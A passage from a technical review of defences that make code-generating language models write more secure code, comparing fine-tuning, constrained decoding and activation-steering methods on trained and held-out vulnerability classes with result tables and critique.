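| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 63.3% → 83.3% | 90.8% → 98.8% | 24.8 | 18.2 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 67.7% → 83.3% | 75.8% → 82.5% | 17.4 | 11.8 | 5.6 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 59.2% → 70.0% | 74.7% → 81.0% | 12.5 | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 47.5% → 60.0% | 98.3% → 81.2% | 2.0 | 12.3 | −10.3 |

On average, function contributed 17 of the 19 points gained on held-out classes, and security about two. On trained classes, security contributed nearly 16 of the 17 points and function less than two. SecVecCoder clearly made working code more secure on the classes it trained on, but there is little sign that it did so on the others.

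On StarCoder2-7B, the defence made working code less secure. The share of programs that worked but were insecure rose from 0.8% with the base model to 11.3% with the defence. Despite a small overall gain of two points, about 126 more of the 1,200 programs would pass a developer's tests and still contain the flaw.

One of the split's three limitations is that most of the base models had little room to improve on these scenarios. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and StarCoder2-3B had more room, because about a quarter of their working programs were insecure, and their conditional rates rose by 6.7 and 6.3 points. On trained classes, the same two models gained 5.7 and 15.4 points. The security effect on held-out classes may therefore be real but modest when a model has room to improve.

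Another is that some functional tests in the held-out set also check security. In two of the CWE-732 scenarios, the test checks the file's permissions, and in one CWE-20 scenario it checks that the program refuses forbidden web addresses. A program that ignores these requirements fails the functional test, so teaching the model to meet them would raise the functional rate. These three scenarios can contribute at most 25 points of the 39-point rise in that rate on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so they could explain much of it but not all.

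The split also can't show how secure the newly working programs would have been without the defence. The base model's conditional rate covers only the programs that already worked, which may have come from easier scenarios. Rates for each scenario would help, but the paper gives only averages for the held-out test.

It is unclear why so many more programs worked. The base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed the tests about half as often as the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder model, so many of its failures probably came from a quirk in how it responded to the prompts rather than a lack of ability. Fine-tuning on similar programming tasks might remove such a quirk. However, subtracting the insecure vector without adding the secure one also raised the 7B model's functional rate on trained classes, from 81.2% to 96.0%. Extra training on programming tasks would not explain that increase, because subtraction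 should undo the effect of any such training in the vulnerable copy.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of removing each vector only on trained classes. Removing the secure vector lowered the secure-and-functional rate by an average of 8.0 points, and removing the insecure one lowered it by 11.1. Repeating these tests on the held-out scenarios, and adding a version fine-tuned on programs with no security content, would show whether the security training produced the held-out gain.

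### SafeCoder's lead on StarCoder2

SafeCoder beat SecVecCoder by 19.3 points on StarCoder2-3B and 29.6 points on StarCoder2-7B. Wang and colleagues suggest that this was because SafeCoder had trained on the classes in the test. The examples that He and colleagues collected for SafeCoder include 66 of deserialisation (CWE-502), 13 of buffer overflow (CWE-119) and one of incorrect permission (CWE-732), but none of improper input validation (CWE-20).

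Nine of the 12 scenarios are therefore not a held-out test for SafeCoder. The SafeCoder paper's own test of trained classes has tasks that closely match four of them: copying a string into a buffer, indexing an array, saving a configuration file and saving a file with restricted access.

Training on the classes explains only part of SafeCoder's lead. When the lead is split as before, about 5 points come from function and 14 from security on StarCoder2-3B, and about 15 and 14 on StarCoder2-7B. SafeCoder also trains on 33,000 ordinary coding tasks, which probably helped its programs work.

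On StarCoder2-7B, SafeCoder's training explains little of even the security part, since it raised the conditional rate only from the base model's 98.3% to 99.1%. The 14-point difference exists because SecVecCoder lowered the rate to 81.2%.

SecVecCoder's weak results here may be related to the angle between its vectors. The two StarCoder2 models were the only ones for which LPO produced nearly perpendicular vectors instead of opposed ones, and they had the smallest held-out gains. But the angle does not predict SecVecCoder's results well overall. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B had the most strongly opposed vectors of the six models and the smallest gain on trained classes, at 2.1 points.

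SCoDE's results are further evidence that including a class in the training data does not ensure that a defence works on it. Its data cover the same three classes as SafeCoder's, but its secure-and-functional rate on StarCoder2-3B was 17.7%, less than half the base model's.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

With 12 scenarios, the comparison can show large failures and large gains, but it can't rank defences with close scores. SafeCoder's lead of 0.7 points on DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B is less than a tenth of one scenario, while the 39.1-point gain on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is worth nearly five scenarios. If five scenarios went from failure to success and the rest stayed the same, the probability of all five changes being improvements by chance would be 1 in 32. That is reasonable but not strong evidence that the defence would help with other tasks like these.

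Testing six models makes it less likely that a result is peculiar to one of them. It adds much less evidence about other tasks, since every model was tested on the same 12. DeepGuard's failure is convincing mainly because the comparison only has to disprove a general claim. A defence that loses 18 points on one model and gains none on the others does not reliably protect held-out classes, whatever its average in a larger test.

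The other defences' scores also depend on who trained them. Huang and colleagues had earlier measured a secure-and-functional rate of 52.7% on trained classes for SafeCoder on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Wang and colleagues measured 77.9% for the same defence, model and benchmark. On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the two teams measured 58.1% and 79.3% respectively. Their scores for the undefended models differed by only about three points, so most of the discrepancy must come from how they trained or ran SafeCoder. These differences of more than 20 points are larger than most of the gaps between defences in the held-out table.

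## Constrained decoding: rules instead of training data

All six defences in that comparison learn from labelled examples of secure and vulnerable code. Constrained decoding needs no such examples. In the version that Fu and colleagues published in 2024 with the CodeGuard+ benchmark, a developer lists pieces of code that a program must or must not contain, and the decoding procedure enforces the list.

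### Rules as pieces of text

Fu and colleagues wrote rules for all 91 CodeGuard+ prompts. Each rule is either a keyword or a short template with gaps for variable names.

| Task | Must contain | Must not contain |
|---|---|---|
| Read a field from YAML data (CWE-502) | `yaml.safe_load` | `yaml.load` |
| Return the array element a user chooses (CWE-119) | `if ({i} >= 0 && {i} < {size})` | – |
| Let only a file's owner read or write it (CWE-732) | `00600` | – |
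| Delete an email address from a database (CWE-89) | – | `+ {var}`, `format({var})`, `% {var}`, `'%s'` |
| Save statistics to a file (CWE-416) | – | `buffer` |

They argue that an undergraduate security course gives a developer enough knowledge to write such rules. That may be true of the individual rules, but the developer must also know which flaw to expect. For example, the last rule in the table bans the variable's name from the rest of the program, and is meant to stop the program from using memory it has already released. This ban would make no sense for almost any other task.

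### Enforcing a bounds check token by token

Suppose a model has to complete this C function:

```c
// return the value at index, or -1 if index is out of bounds
int get_value(int *array, int len, int index) {
```

Filling the template's gaps gives the required phrase `if (index >= 0 && index < len)`. Fu and colleagues enforce it with constrained beam sampling, which keeps 25 partial programs, called beams, at every step. The procedure extends the beams with tokens sampled from the model's probabilities, skipping any that might lead to a banned phrase. It also copies beams and adds the next token of the required phrase to the copies, however low that token's probability.

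It then has to choose 25 beams from this larger set. Suppose the model gives the incomplete check `if (index < len)` a probability of 0.9 and the full check 0.02. A procedure that kept only the most likely beams would probably drop the full check. Constrained beam sampling instead groups the beams by how much of the required phrase they contain and takes the most likely ones from each group. It compares the full check only with beams that contain as much of the phrase, so it can keep the full check despite its low probability. Once the phrase is complete, the model continues as usual, probably with `return array[index];`.

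The rule covers only the presence of the phrase, not its position. This program also satisfies it:

```c
    int value = array[index];
    if (index >= 0 && index < len) return value;
    return -1;
```

The program reads outside the array before the check runs. Ordinary functional tests might not catch this, because the function still returns −1 for a bad index.

### Revising the whole program at once

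Decoding from left to right has another limit. A half-written program that hasn't yet cleaned a user's input may still do so later, so the procedure can't tell whether it will be secure. Fu and colleagues therefore also adapted MuCoLa, a method for ordinary text that revises all the output tokens together. It represents each token as a vector and searches for an output with low energy, where the energy is

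E = −log P(y | x) + Σ λᵢ (fᵢ − εᵢ) + Σ λⱼ (εⱼ − fⱼ)

The first term is low when the model assigns the output y a high probability given the prompt x. The first sum covers required phrases and the second covers banned ones. For each phrase, f measures how far the output is from containing it, ε is the threshold for counting it as present, and λ is the weight of the rule.

To calculate f for the bounds check, MuCoLa picks a likely position in the program and compares the vectors there with the tokens of the phrase. It turns the distances into probabilities and averages their negative logarithms. f is 0.11 if every token has a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if every token has a probability of 0.01. Each round moves the vectors in a direction that lowers the energy, adds random noise and replaces each vector with that of the nearest real token. While f stays above the threshold, λ grows, which increases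 the pressure to include the check. The search stops after at most 500 rounds.

MuCoLa worked badly on StarCoder2-3B, the only model Fu and colleagues tried it on. Its functional rate was 46.1%, compared with 77.6% for beam sampling without rules. Its conditional security rate of 66.7% was the highest of any method on that model, but the secure-and-functional rate fell from 46.1% to 39.6%. Fu and colleagues found that MuCoLa did poorly on phrases of many tokens and mixed up similar punctuation marks, such as `[` and `(`. It was designed for prose, where such mistakes matter much less than in code.

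### Results with and without rules

Constrained beam sampling did much better. The table compares it with beam sampling without rules on all 91 prompts, using 25 beams for both. A program counted as secure only if neither CodeQL nor a second analyser, Sonar, flagged it.

| Model | Functional rate, without → with rules | Secure-and-functional rate, without → with rules |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 61.4% → 61.1% | 33.8% → 51.3% |
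| CodeGen-2.7B with SVEN's prefix | 55.2% → 54.2% | 36.3% → 46.3% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 77.6% → 70.8% | 46.1% → 59.6% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 78.4% → 76.2% | 50.5% → 59.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 82.2% → 72.2% | 49.9% → 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 80.7% → 71.9% | 46.6% → 58.0% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 81.7% → 69.8% | 49.0% → 60.9% |

CodeGen with rules reached 51.25%, compared with 36.3% for SVEN's prefix without rules. The rules hardly changed CodeGen's functional rate, so the gain came from making working programs safer. Combining the prefix with the rules scored lower than the rules alone, and Fu and colleagues suspect this is because the prefix makes programs work less often.

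The rules also helped every stronger model, but those models lost between 2 and 12 points of functionality. *AdapTrack* (2025) describes how constraints can cause such losses by pushing a model into unnatural code that satisfies them but differs from what the model was going to write. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) argues that constraints do harm when the programs they allow, the programs the task needs and the programs the model tends to write don't match. A strong model may be able to prevent an integer overflow in several ways, for example, but a rule that requires the text `INT_MAX` limits it to one.

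The comparison favours the rules in one respect. Without rules, each model wrote ten programs per prompt and all ten counted. With rules, Fu and colleagues generated programs until ten satisfied the rules or they had made 100 attempts, and they scored only the programs that satisfied the rules. A prompt with no such program scored zero. The 51.25% is therefore the chance that an accepted program is good, rather than the chance that a single attempt is. The paper doesn't test filtering the output of ordinary beam sampling with the same rules, which would show how much of the gain comes from this selection and how much from steering the model.

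### Against defences that learn

Huang and colleagues later compared how often constrained decoding and learned defences, including their own DeepGuard, produced code that was both secure and functional. They used 17 scenarios from the nine vulnerability classes SVEN was trained on.

| Model | Base | SVEN | SafeCoder | Constrained decoding | DeepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 69.6% | 70.5% | 52.7% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
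| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.9% | 61.1% | 67.4% | 70.3% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.0% | 61.0% | 52.2% | 76.5% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 68.8% | 68.1% | 58.1% | 75.8% | 70.4% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 61.8% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 63.8% | 80.7% |

Constrained decoding was the best defence on both DeepSeek models but did worse than DeepGuard on the other three. On Seed-Coder it did barely better than no defence, partly because the functional rate fell from 84.9% to 77.1%. It averaged 71.5% over the five models, compared with 67.0% for SVEN and 74.8% for DeepGuard.

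That result is strong for a method with no training, since the learned defences had trained on these same classes. But it does not cover held-out classes, and Wang and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their six-defence comparison on the 12 held-out scenarios.

### What "held-out" means for a rule

Fu and colleagues come closest to a held-out test by reporting separate results for the 58 prompts outside SVEN's trained classes. They omit most of the matching results for the other 33 prompts, but readers can calculate these from the overall averages.

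| Model and decoding | 33 prompts, SVEN's trained classes | 58 prompts, other classes |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN, no rules | 51.1% | 27.9% |
| SVEN, with rules | 57.6% | 39.8% |
| CodeGen, with rules | 63.5% | 44.3% |
| StarCoder2-3B, with rules | 70.4% | 53.4% |

Adding rules to SVEN raised its rate by 12 points on vulnerability classes it was not trained on and by 6.6 points on those it was. This difference would be expected if the rules supplied knowledge that SVEN's prefix had not learned.

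The table also gives new evidence on SVEN's fall from 51.1% to 27.9%. CodeGen with rules fell by 19 points between the same two groups of prompts, although it had no security training. Either the 58 prompts are harder or the rules for them are weaker. If the prompts are harder, most of SVEN's fall would have happened without any failure to generalise. Fu and colleagues also note that StarCoder2's 53.4% is almost double SVEN's 27.9%, but CodeGen's 44.3% is the fairer comparison because StarCoder2 is a stronger model than the one SVEN protects.

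Fu and colleagues knew which flaw each prompt was meant to provoke and wrote a rule for it, so none of these classes was held out from the rules. A learned defence has to infer the repair for a held-out class from repairs for other classes, whereas in constrained decoding a person supplies the repair. Covering new classes is still difficult, but the work is writing specifications instead of collecting data. *SoK* (2026), a review of secure code generation, makes the related argument that the form of security knowledge a method can use depends on when the method acts.

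Rules differ in how many vulnerability classes they cover. The bounds check works for prompts from three classes. "Use safe libraries" covers 42 prompts from 17 classes, but it combines many separate rules. Requiring `yaml.safe_load` does nothing for a program that uses pickle, and would break a program that has no YAML to load. Someone therefore has to decide which rules apply to each request. That decision is easy for a benchmark prompt with a CWE number in its name, but it is most of the difficulty with an ordinary request from a developer who hasn't thought about deserialisation.

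### Do the rules work on new tasks?

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, object that constrained decoding requires developers to write the constraints by hand and that the constraints work only for predefined uses. They also found that the procedure returns no code when a program lacks the required text, and they conclude that such token-based checks are ineffective for new datasets or tasks.

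Their own measurements are kinder to the method. They ran it on CodeGuard+ and CWEval, and the table gives the secure-and-functional rates.

| Model and benchmark | No defence | Constrained decoding | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, CodeGuard+ | 49.7% | 59.2% | 19% |
| Llama3.1-8B, CWEval | 13.6% | 15.9% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, CodeGuard+ | 52.8% | 62.4% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, CWEval | 16.8% | 19.2% | 14% |

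The gain falls from more than nine points on CodeGuard+ to about two on CWEval, but the models wrote far fewer good programs on CWEval to begin with, and the relative gains are similar. If Wendlinger and colleagues reused the CodeGuard+ rules on CWEval, the gain is modest evidence that the rules carry over to new tasks. If they wrote new rules, it shows only that the method works again when someone repeats the manual work.

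In the paper that proposed SCS-Code, which adds a vector for secure code to a model's internal state, constrained decoding also beat that method on CodeGuard+. Combining the two did best, at 61.6% and 63.5%, but still failed on some classes. For code injection (CWE-94), seven of DeepSeek-Coder's ten programs were duplicates, and the three distinct programs all worked but were insecure.

### Rules that cover more than one task

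Fu and colleagues suggest mining constraints automatically from real projects, which would reduce the manual work. Storhaug, Li and Hu had earlier avoided hand-written phrases in *Efficient Avoidance of Vulnerabilities in Auto-completed Smart Contract Code Using Vulnerability-constrained Decoding* (2023). They trained a model to mark vulnerable code with special labels, then set the labels' logits to minus infinity so that it could never write them. This made 39 vulnerable completions secure and left 19 vulnerable. However, the model has to learn the labels from labelled contracts, which again raises the question of whether the defence works on classes absent from its training data. The model also often failed to write a secure alternative once the vulnerable code was blocked.

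A more recent approach uses rules about what a program does instead of what text it contains. *AGDecode* (2026) lets a developer specify properties of a program's meaning, and uses automatic solvers to check whether a partial program can still be completed so that it satisfies them. Such a rule could in principle require a bounds check before every array access, whatever the variables are called, which would prevent the late check shown earlier. Someone still has to write the specification, but they could reuse it across many tasks.

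Shao, Cardei and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models*, constrain a diffusion language model with the rules already built into a static analyser. Such a model starts with a program made only of blanks and fills them in over many rounds, so a draft of the whole program exists early on. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) recommends these models for security because a tool can check the whole draft. Fu and colleagues tried MuCoLa for the same reason.

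At selected rounds, the analyser looks for flaws in the draft. It reports where each one is and whether the repair should replace or insert code, and gives a hint about the fix. The method then blanks out the affected region, adds space if necessary and passes the feedback to the model, which fills the region in again. The method does not retrain the diffusion model. On CWEval, 34.3% of its programs were both secure and functional, compared with 12.0% for the best earlier diffusion method.

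CWEval runs the programs, so this gain can't come merely from satisfying the analyser. The method also doesn't need task-specific rules, which addresses much of the criticism of Fu and colleagues' version. But it doesn't cover vulnerability classes for which the analyser has no rule. The two headline figures are averages over CWEval's tasks, so they don't show which classes improved.

### Contrasting prompts instead of writing rules

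A data-free defence could also try to use what the model already knows. The contrastive formula described for SCoDE needs two sets of logits. Both could come from the same model, prompted once to write secure code and once to write insecure code, instead of from a trained matrix. If the parameterised query's logit is one point higher under the secure instruction than under the insecure one, and the unsafe query's logit is the same under both, a strength of 1 raises the parameterised query's probability from 0.40 to 0.64. This method would need neither labelled pairs nor a rule for each class.

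Data-free contrastive decoding could work only if the instructions change the model's preferences in the right direction. In SVEN's experiments, a comment calling the code secure gave no control over CodeGen, so the two sets of logits would not have differed usefully. Newer models do respond, but unpredictably. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a security instruction raised the secure-and-functional rate from 61.8% to 74.5% on Seed-Coder-8B and lowered it from 69.6% to 62.3% on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. There appear to be no published security results for purely data-free contrastive decoding, either overall or by vulnerability class. Contrasting a pretrained model with a security-tuned one would need labelled data for the tuning.

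The closest method with security results is POSec, which Sivapiran (2026) presents in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto. POSec automatically rewrites the prompt to emphasise security. During decoding, it also increases the prompt's weight before each new token, because models' attention to their instructions weakens as the output grows. Sivapiran reports security improvements of 20% to 33% on CWEval across eight models, with ten attempts per task.

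POSec doesn't change the model's weights, but its prompt optimiser learns from examples of secure code, including one that shows how to prevent server-side request forgery (CWE-918). The headline gains don't separate vulnerability classes that appear in those examples from classes that don't. They may also overstate the benefit, because POSec first runs the undefended model, tests its programs and applies the new prompt only to the tasks that failed. Some of those tasks might have succeeded on a second try with the original prompt.

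## Activation steering: one security direction or one per weakness

Activation steering adds a chosen vector to a model's hidden state while it writes. Whether this can protect held-out classes depends on how the model represents insecurity. If SQL injection, unsafe deserialisation and buffer overflows all move the hidden state in the same direction, a vector learned from SQL injection could also reduce the other two. If each class has an unrelated direction, that vector would do nothing for the others.

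### Computing a steering vector

Researchers run a model on secure/vulnerable pairs, record its hidden state h at one layer, and subtract the averages:

v = mean(h_secure) − mean(h_vulnerable)

During generation, they add a multiple of this vector to the hidden state at each token:

h′ = h + αv

The strength α is usually positive, and a negative value should make the code less secure. Wang and colleagues do a similar subtraction for SecVecCoder, but with weights instead of hidden states.

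Subtracting the activations of the two programs in a pair mostly cancels what the programs share and leaves a difference that includes the repair. If every pair comes from one vulnerability class, this method can't separate that class's repair from security in general. Averaging the differences over many classes keeps mainly what the repairs have in common.

Researchers could look for a common direction by comparing the vectors for different vulnerability classes, or by training a probe on one class and testing it on another. The most direct test is to steer with one class's vector while the model writes code prone to a different flaw. The three steering defences described next were published without any of these tests, but later studies of hidden states included all of them.

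### Nine probes and nine corrections

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each vulnerability class needs its own correction vector. The method trains one probe for each of SVEN's nine classes, on 50 to 150 programs per class. At every token, it uses each probe to check whether the hidden state is heading towards that class of vulnerability, and adds the correction vector for every class detected.

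The corrections shrink as the program gets longer, because otherwise they accumulate and damage the code. Removing this decay lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's HumanEval score from 82.0% to 69.6%.

Yu and colleagues computed the corrections in four ways. The table compares three of them: the mean difference, the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary, and the output of a small trained network. Security is the raw rate on SVEN's test scenarios, and function is the HumanEval score.

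| Correction | 3B, security | 3B, function | 7B, security | 7B, function | 14B, security | 14B, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 70.2% | 76.8% | 79.9% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Mean difference | 84.7% | 73.9% | 84.0% | 81.4% | 88.5% | 80.2% |
| Probe boundary | 83.3% | 74.5% | 84.3% | 82.0% | 87.5% | 78.9% |
| Trained network | 84.9% | 70.8% | 85.7% | 81.2% | 88.0% | 82.0% |

Only the 7B model became clearly more secure. The version using the trained network gained 8.9 points in security and 1.3 in functionality, and the version using the probe boundary gained 7.5 and 2.1. The abstract reports that the model gained 8.9 and 2.1 points "simultaneously", but those two figures come from different versions.

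Yu and colleagues tested whether corrections transfer between models, with mixed results, but not whether they transfer between vulnerability classes. The method is unlikely to work on held-out classes because it has no probes for them. It would correct a held-out flaw only if the flaw triggered a probe for another class and that class's correction also worked on it.

The choice of layer makes this less likely. The corrections worked best at the last block, where adding a fixed vector is almost the same as adding a fixed bias to each token's logit. The mixture therefore resembles nine versions of DeepGuard's token list, one per class.

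The nine corrections may have little in common. Yu and colleagues subtracted all nine at once to make code less secure, and if the corrections shared a strong direction, their effects should have added up. With mean-difference vectors, however, the raw security rate fell by only 5.0 points on the 3B model, 1.3 on the 7B and 0.7 on the 14B. The team suggests that the corrections partly cancelled out. The decay or a poorly chosen strength could also explain the small effect. Measuring the angles between the vectors would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

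### One vector from 50 Python pairs

SCS-Code, the method that Wendlinger and colleagues combined with constrained decoding, uses the same vector for all vulnerability classes and languages. To compute it, they show the model a secure and an insecure Python program, labelled A and B, and ask which it would choose. They append each answer in turn and subtract the hidden state for the insecure choice from the hidden state for the secure one. About 50 pairs of programs were enough, since the resulting vector was 99% aligned with the one computed from all the pairs.

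They add the vector at the layer where it most often changes the model's choice between A and B. This was layer 12 or 13 in most models and layer 15 in StarCoder2. The table gives results on all 91 CodeGuard+ prompts, with α set to −1, 0 and 1.

| Model | Secure-and-functional rate, vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | Conditional security rate, no steering → added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
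| Llama2-7B | 31.6% | 33.0% | 34.9% | 45.8% → 50.1% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 50.6% | 49.7% | 52.9% | 61.5% → 61.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.1% | 44.2% | 48.7% | 57.3% → 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47.3% | 52.8% | 60.3% | 60.0% → 65.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 42.9% | 42.1% | 48.2% | 57.4% → 62.8% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 42.2% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 56.3% → 61.0% |

The vector raised the secure-and-functional rate by an average of four points, and working programs became more secure on all six models, though barely on Llama3.1. Random vectors of the same length slightly lowered Llama3.1's secure-and-functional rate, to 49.0%, so the vector's direction matters. On CWEval, which covers five languages, the Python vector raised the rate by one to three points on the four models tested.

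CodeGuard+ covers 34 classes, so these gains could include protection for classes absent from the 50 pairs. But Wendlinger and colleagues don't list the classes in those pairs or give results by class for the unsteered models. They do give some results by class for steered Llama3.1. Most of its programs for code injection (CWE-94) and log injection (CWE-117) worked, but none were secure, so a general vector evidently does not protect against every class.

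The reported comparisons are between vectors from different languages, not different vulnerability classes. On Llama3.1, the Python vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the C++ vector and 0.58 with the Java vector. Flaws differ between languages, so this is indirect evidence for a common security direction. But all the vectors come from the same multiple-choice question, so part of the similarity could reflect choosing the better answer. A vector for functional correctness, built from the same kind of question, had a similarity of only 0.02 with the Python security vector on Llama3.1. That is evidence against this explanation, but the similarity was 0.44 on DeepSeek-Coder.

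Llama3.1 also represents differences between kinds of flaw. The team labelled vulnerable programs by flaw (unsafe `eval` calls, deserialisation, memory errors or poor input validation) and reduced each hidden state to two numbers. A linear classifier could still partly separate the four groups, with an F1 score of up to 0.72 (1 would be perfect). But the classifier may be detecting differences in what the programs do, since a program that loads stored objects differs from one that copies memory even when both are safe. The model could therefore still have a security direction common to all four groups.

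### Five classes with separate vectors

In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) give each vulnerability class its own steering vectors and its own places to add them. Their dataset, CodeSec-Pairs, contains 9,342 pairs of Python programs written by Llama-3.1-8B, covering five classes. For each task, the model wrote ten programs from an ordinary prompt and ten from a prompt asking for a flaw, and CodeQL sorted them into secure and vulnerable. Yan and Yao computed the vectors only from pairs in which both programs came from the same ordinary prompt, so the vectors can't simply represent an instruction to write flawed code.

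Instead of changing a whole layer, their method, DuoSteer, changes the outputs of selected attention heads. A head is one of several units that work in parallel within a layer, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 in total. DuoSteer adds one vector for security and another for correctness, usually at largely different heads:

z′ = z + α_s · v_safe/σ + α_c · v_correct/σ

Here z is a head's output, σ is its usual spread, and each term applies only at the heads chosen for it. The correctness vector comes from both working and non-working secure programs.

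For 51 to 70 new tasks per class, CodeQL checked the generated programs for flaws and GPT-4.1 judged whether they completed the task. The combined score is the share judged correct multiplied by the share CodeQL did not flag, which estimates the share of programs that are both secure and functional.

| Class | Flagged | Correct | Combined score | Combined score, settings chosen on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
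| CWE-22, path traversal | 32.9% → 30.0% | 72.9% → 61.4% | 48.9% → 43.0% | 42.0% |
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | 54.9% → 3.9% | 90.2% → 82.3% | 40.7% → 79.1% | 75.9% |
| CWE-94, code injection | 51.0% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 27.5% | 12.5% → 17.2% | 13.4% |
| CWE-295, certificate validation | 5.9% → 7.8% | 41.2% → 60.8% | 38.8% → 56.0% | 49.8% |
| CWE-502, deserialisation | 64.7% → 0% | 58.8% → 94.1% | 20.8% → 94.1% | 94.1% |

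The main results use the settings that scored best on these same tasks, but settings chosen on separate data did nearly as well for most classes. The deserialisation result is less robust than it looks, because when the model sampled its tokens at a temperature of 0.7 instead of always taking the most likely one, the combined score was only 39.6%, up from about 10% without steering. The abstract reports an average fall of 26.9 points in flagged code, but the table gives 26.1. The difference seems to come from counting the small rise on CWE-295 as a fall.

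Qwen2.5-Coder-7B showed a similar pattern when steered with vectors from its own 2,500 pairs. Cross-site scripting improved most, with flagged code falling from 27.5% to 2.0%, while certificate validation stayed at 19.6%.

Yan and Yao did not compare the vectors of different classes, test a probe across classes, or steer one class with another's vector. They write that a new class would need new pairs and a new search for heads.

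Their analysis of the repairs does suggest that the vectors represent particular fixes. In about 71% of the deserialisation pairs, the secure program replaces a dangerous function with a safe one, usually in much the same way, and the security vector alone cut flagged programs by 45 points. Most path traversal pairs have no clear type of repair, and their vector cut flagged programs by six points. The effect of a general security vector should depend less on how uniform the repairs are. However, five classes are too few to establish the pattern, and code injection doesn't fit it well.

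### Accurate probes in the wrong places

A probe can detect a flaw from parts of the hidden state that have no effect on what the model writes next. DeepGuard's layer probes did not rule this out, and Yan and Yao tested it. For each vulnerability class, they switched off the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, one at a time, and measured how much each removal weakened the model's preference for a secure program over a vulnerable one.

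Among the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, a head's rank by probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of steering it, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.02. The most influential head in each class ranked between 64th and 249th. Leaving out the other heads may have hidden a relationship across all 1,024.

The steering results agree. For cross-site scripting, adding the security vector at the heads with the best probes lowered the share of flagged programs only from 54.9% to 52.9%, while adding it at the most influential heads lowered the share to 17.6%. Each reduction comes from the best-scoring settings for that choice of heads, so the steering strengths differ. For deserialisation, the two choices of heads worked almost equally well.

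Yu and colleagues' probes have a more basic weakness. They averaged 82% accuracy on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, but the published scores are consistent with a test of only ten programs per class, five vulnerable and five secure. That model had the most accurate probes of the three models, yet the corrections improved its security by less than a point.

### Testing a probe on other classes

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) tested on five models whether a probe works on vulnerability classes it wasn't trained on. It trained the probe on SVEN's Python pairs for path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection, then applied it to 147 real Python vulnerabilities from other classes, each repaired by changing one function. The probe rated the vulnerable function as riskier than its repaired version in 61% to 67% of cases,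 compared with 50% for guessing. Some information about insecurity is therefore common to different classes, but this probe picked up little of it.

In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) found much stronger transfer in C. They calculated a mean-difference direction for each of four families: memory errors, injection, resource leaks and information disclosure. On average, a direction from one family ordered 83.9% of another family's pairs correctly. Transfer involving injection was weaker, at 70% to 75%.

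The C result probably overstates how much knowledge of security carries over. Its training and test pairs come from the same collection of GitHub repairs, so the direction may partly represent what patched code looks like. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and say they had no comparable set of ordinary code changes to test this against. Wiryadi used separate collections with no projects in common, so 61% to 67% is the more cautious estimate for new Python code.

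Telling a vulnerable program from its repaired version is also easier than judging one program alone. In the C study, a probe given one vulnerable and one secure program from different pairs would score the vulnerable one as riskier only about 65% of the time. A defence that steers only when a probe flags a program depends on this harder judgement, because a half-written program has no repaired version to compare it with. Neither study tried to steer the models.

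### Ten cryptographic repairs and one shared direction

In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) steered models with vectors built without the target category. They built 48,000 code pairs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python, covering ten ways of misusing cryptography, such as fixed keys, short keys and broken hash functions. In five models, vectors for the same mistake in different languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.69, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for different mistakes in the same language.

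Each kind of mistake therefore has mostly its own direction. But unrelated vectors with thousands of dimensions would normally have a similarity very close to zero, so 0.12 does indicate a small common part, and averaging can strengthen it. Suppose ten vectors have equal length and every two of them have a similarity of 0.12. The average of nine then has this similarity to the tenth:

9 × 0.12 / √(9 + 72 × 0.12) = 1.08 / 4.2 ≈ 0.26

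That is about twice the similarity between any two of the vectors. With very many categories, this figure would approach √0.12, or 0.35. This could help explain why training on DiSCo's hundreds of classes protected held-out classes better than training on SafeCoder's 25, although DiSCo changes weights instead of hidden states.

Lu and colleagues' method, CrypSteer, scales every repair vector to the same length and finds a direction that many of them share. For the held-out test, they recalculated this direction without the category being tested. The table gives gains over unsteered models in percentage points. "Valid" means that a program parses or compiles and makes the required cryptographic calls, but they did not run functional tests.

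| Model | Secure, all categories | Secure, target left out | Secure and valid, all categories | Secure and valid, target left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.0 | 13.2 | 9.7 | 8.6 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 10.4 | 8.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.8 | 10.2 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 6.9 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

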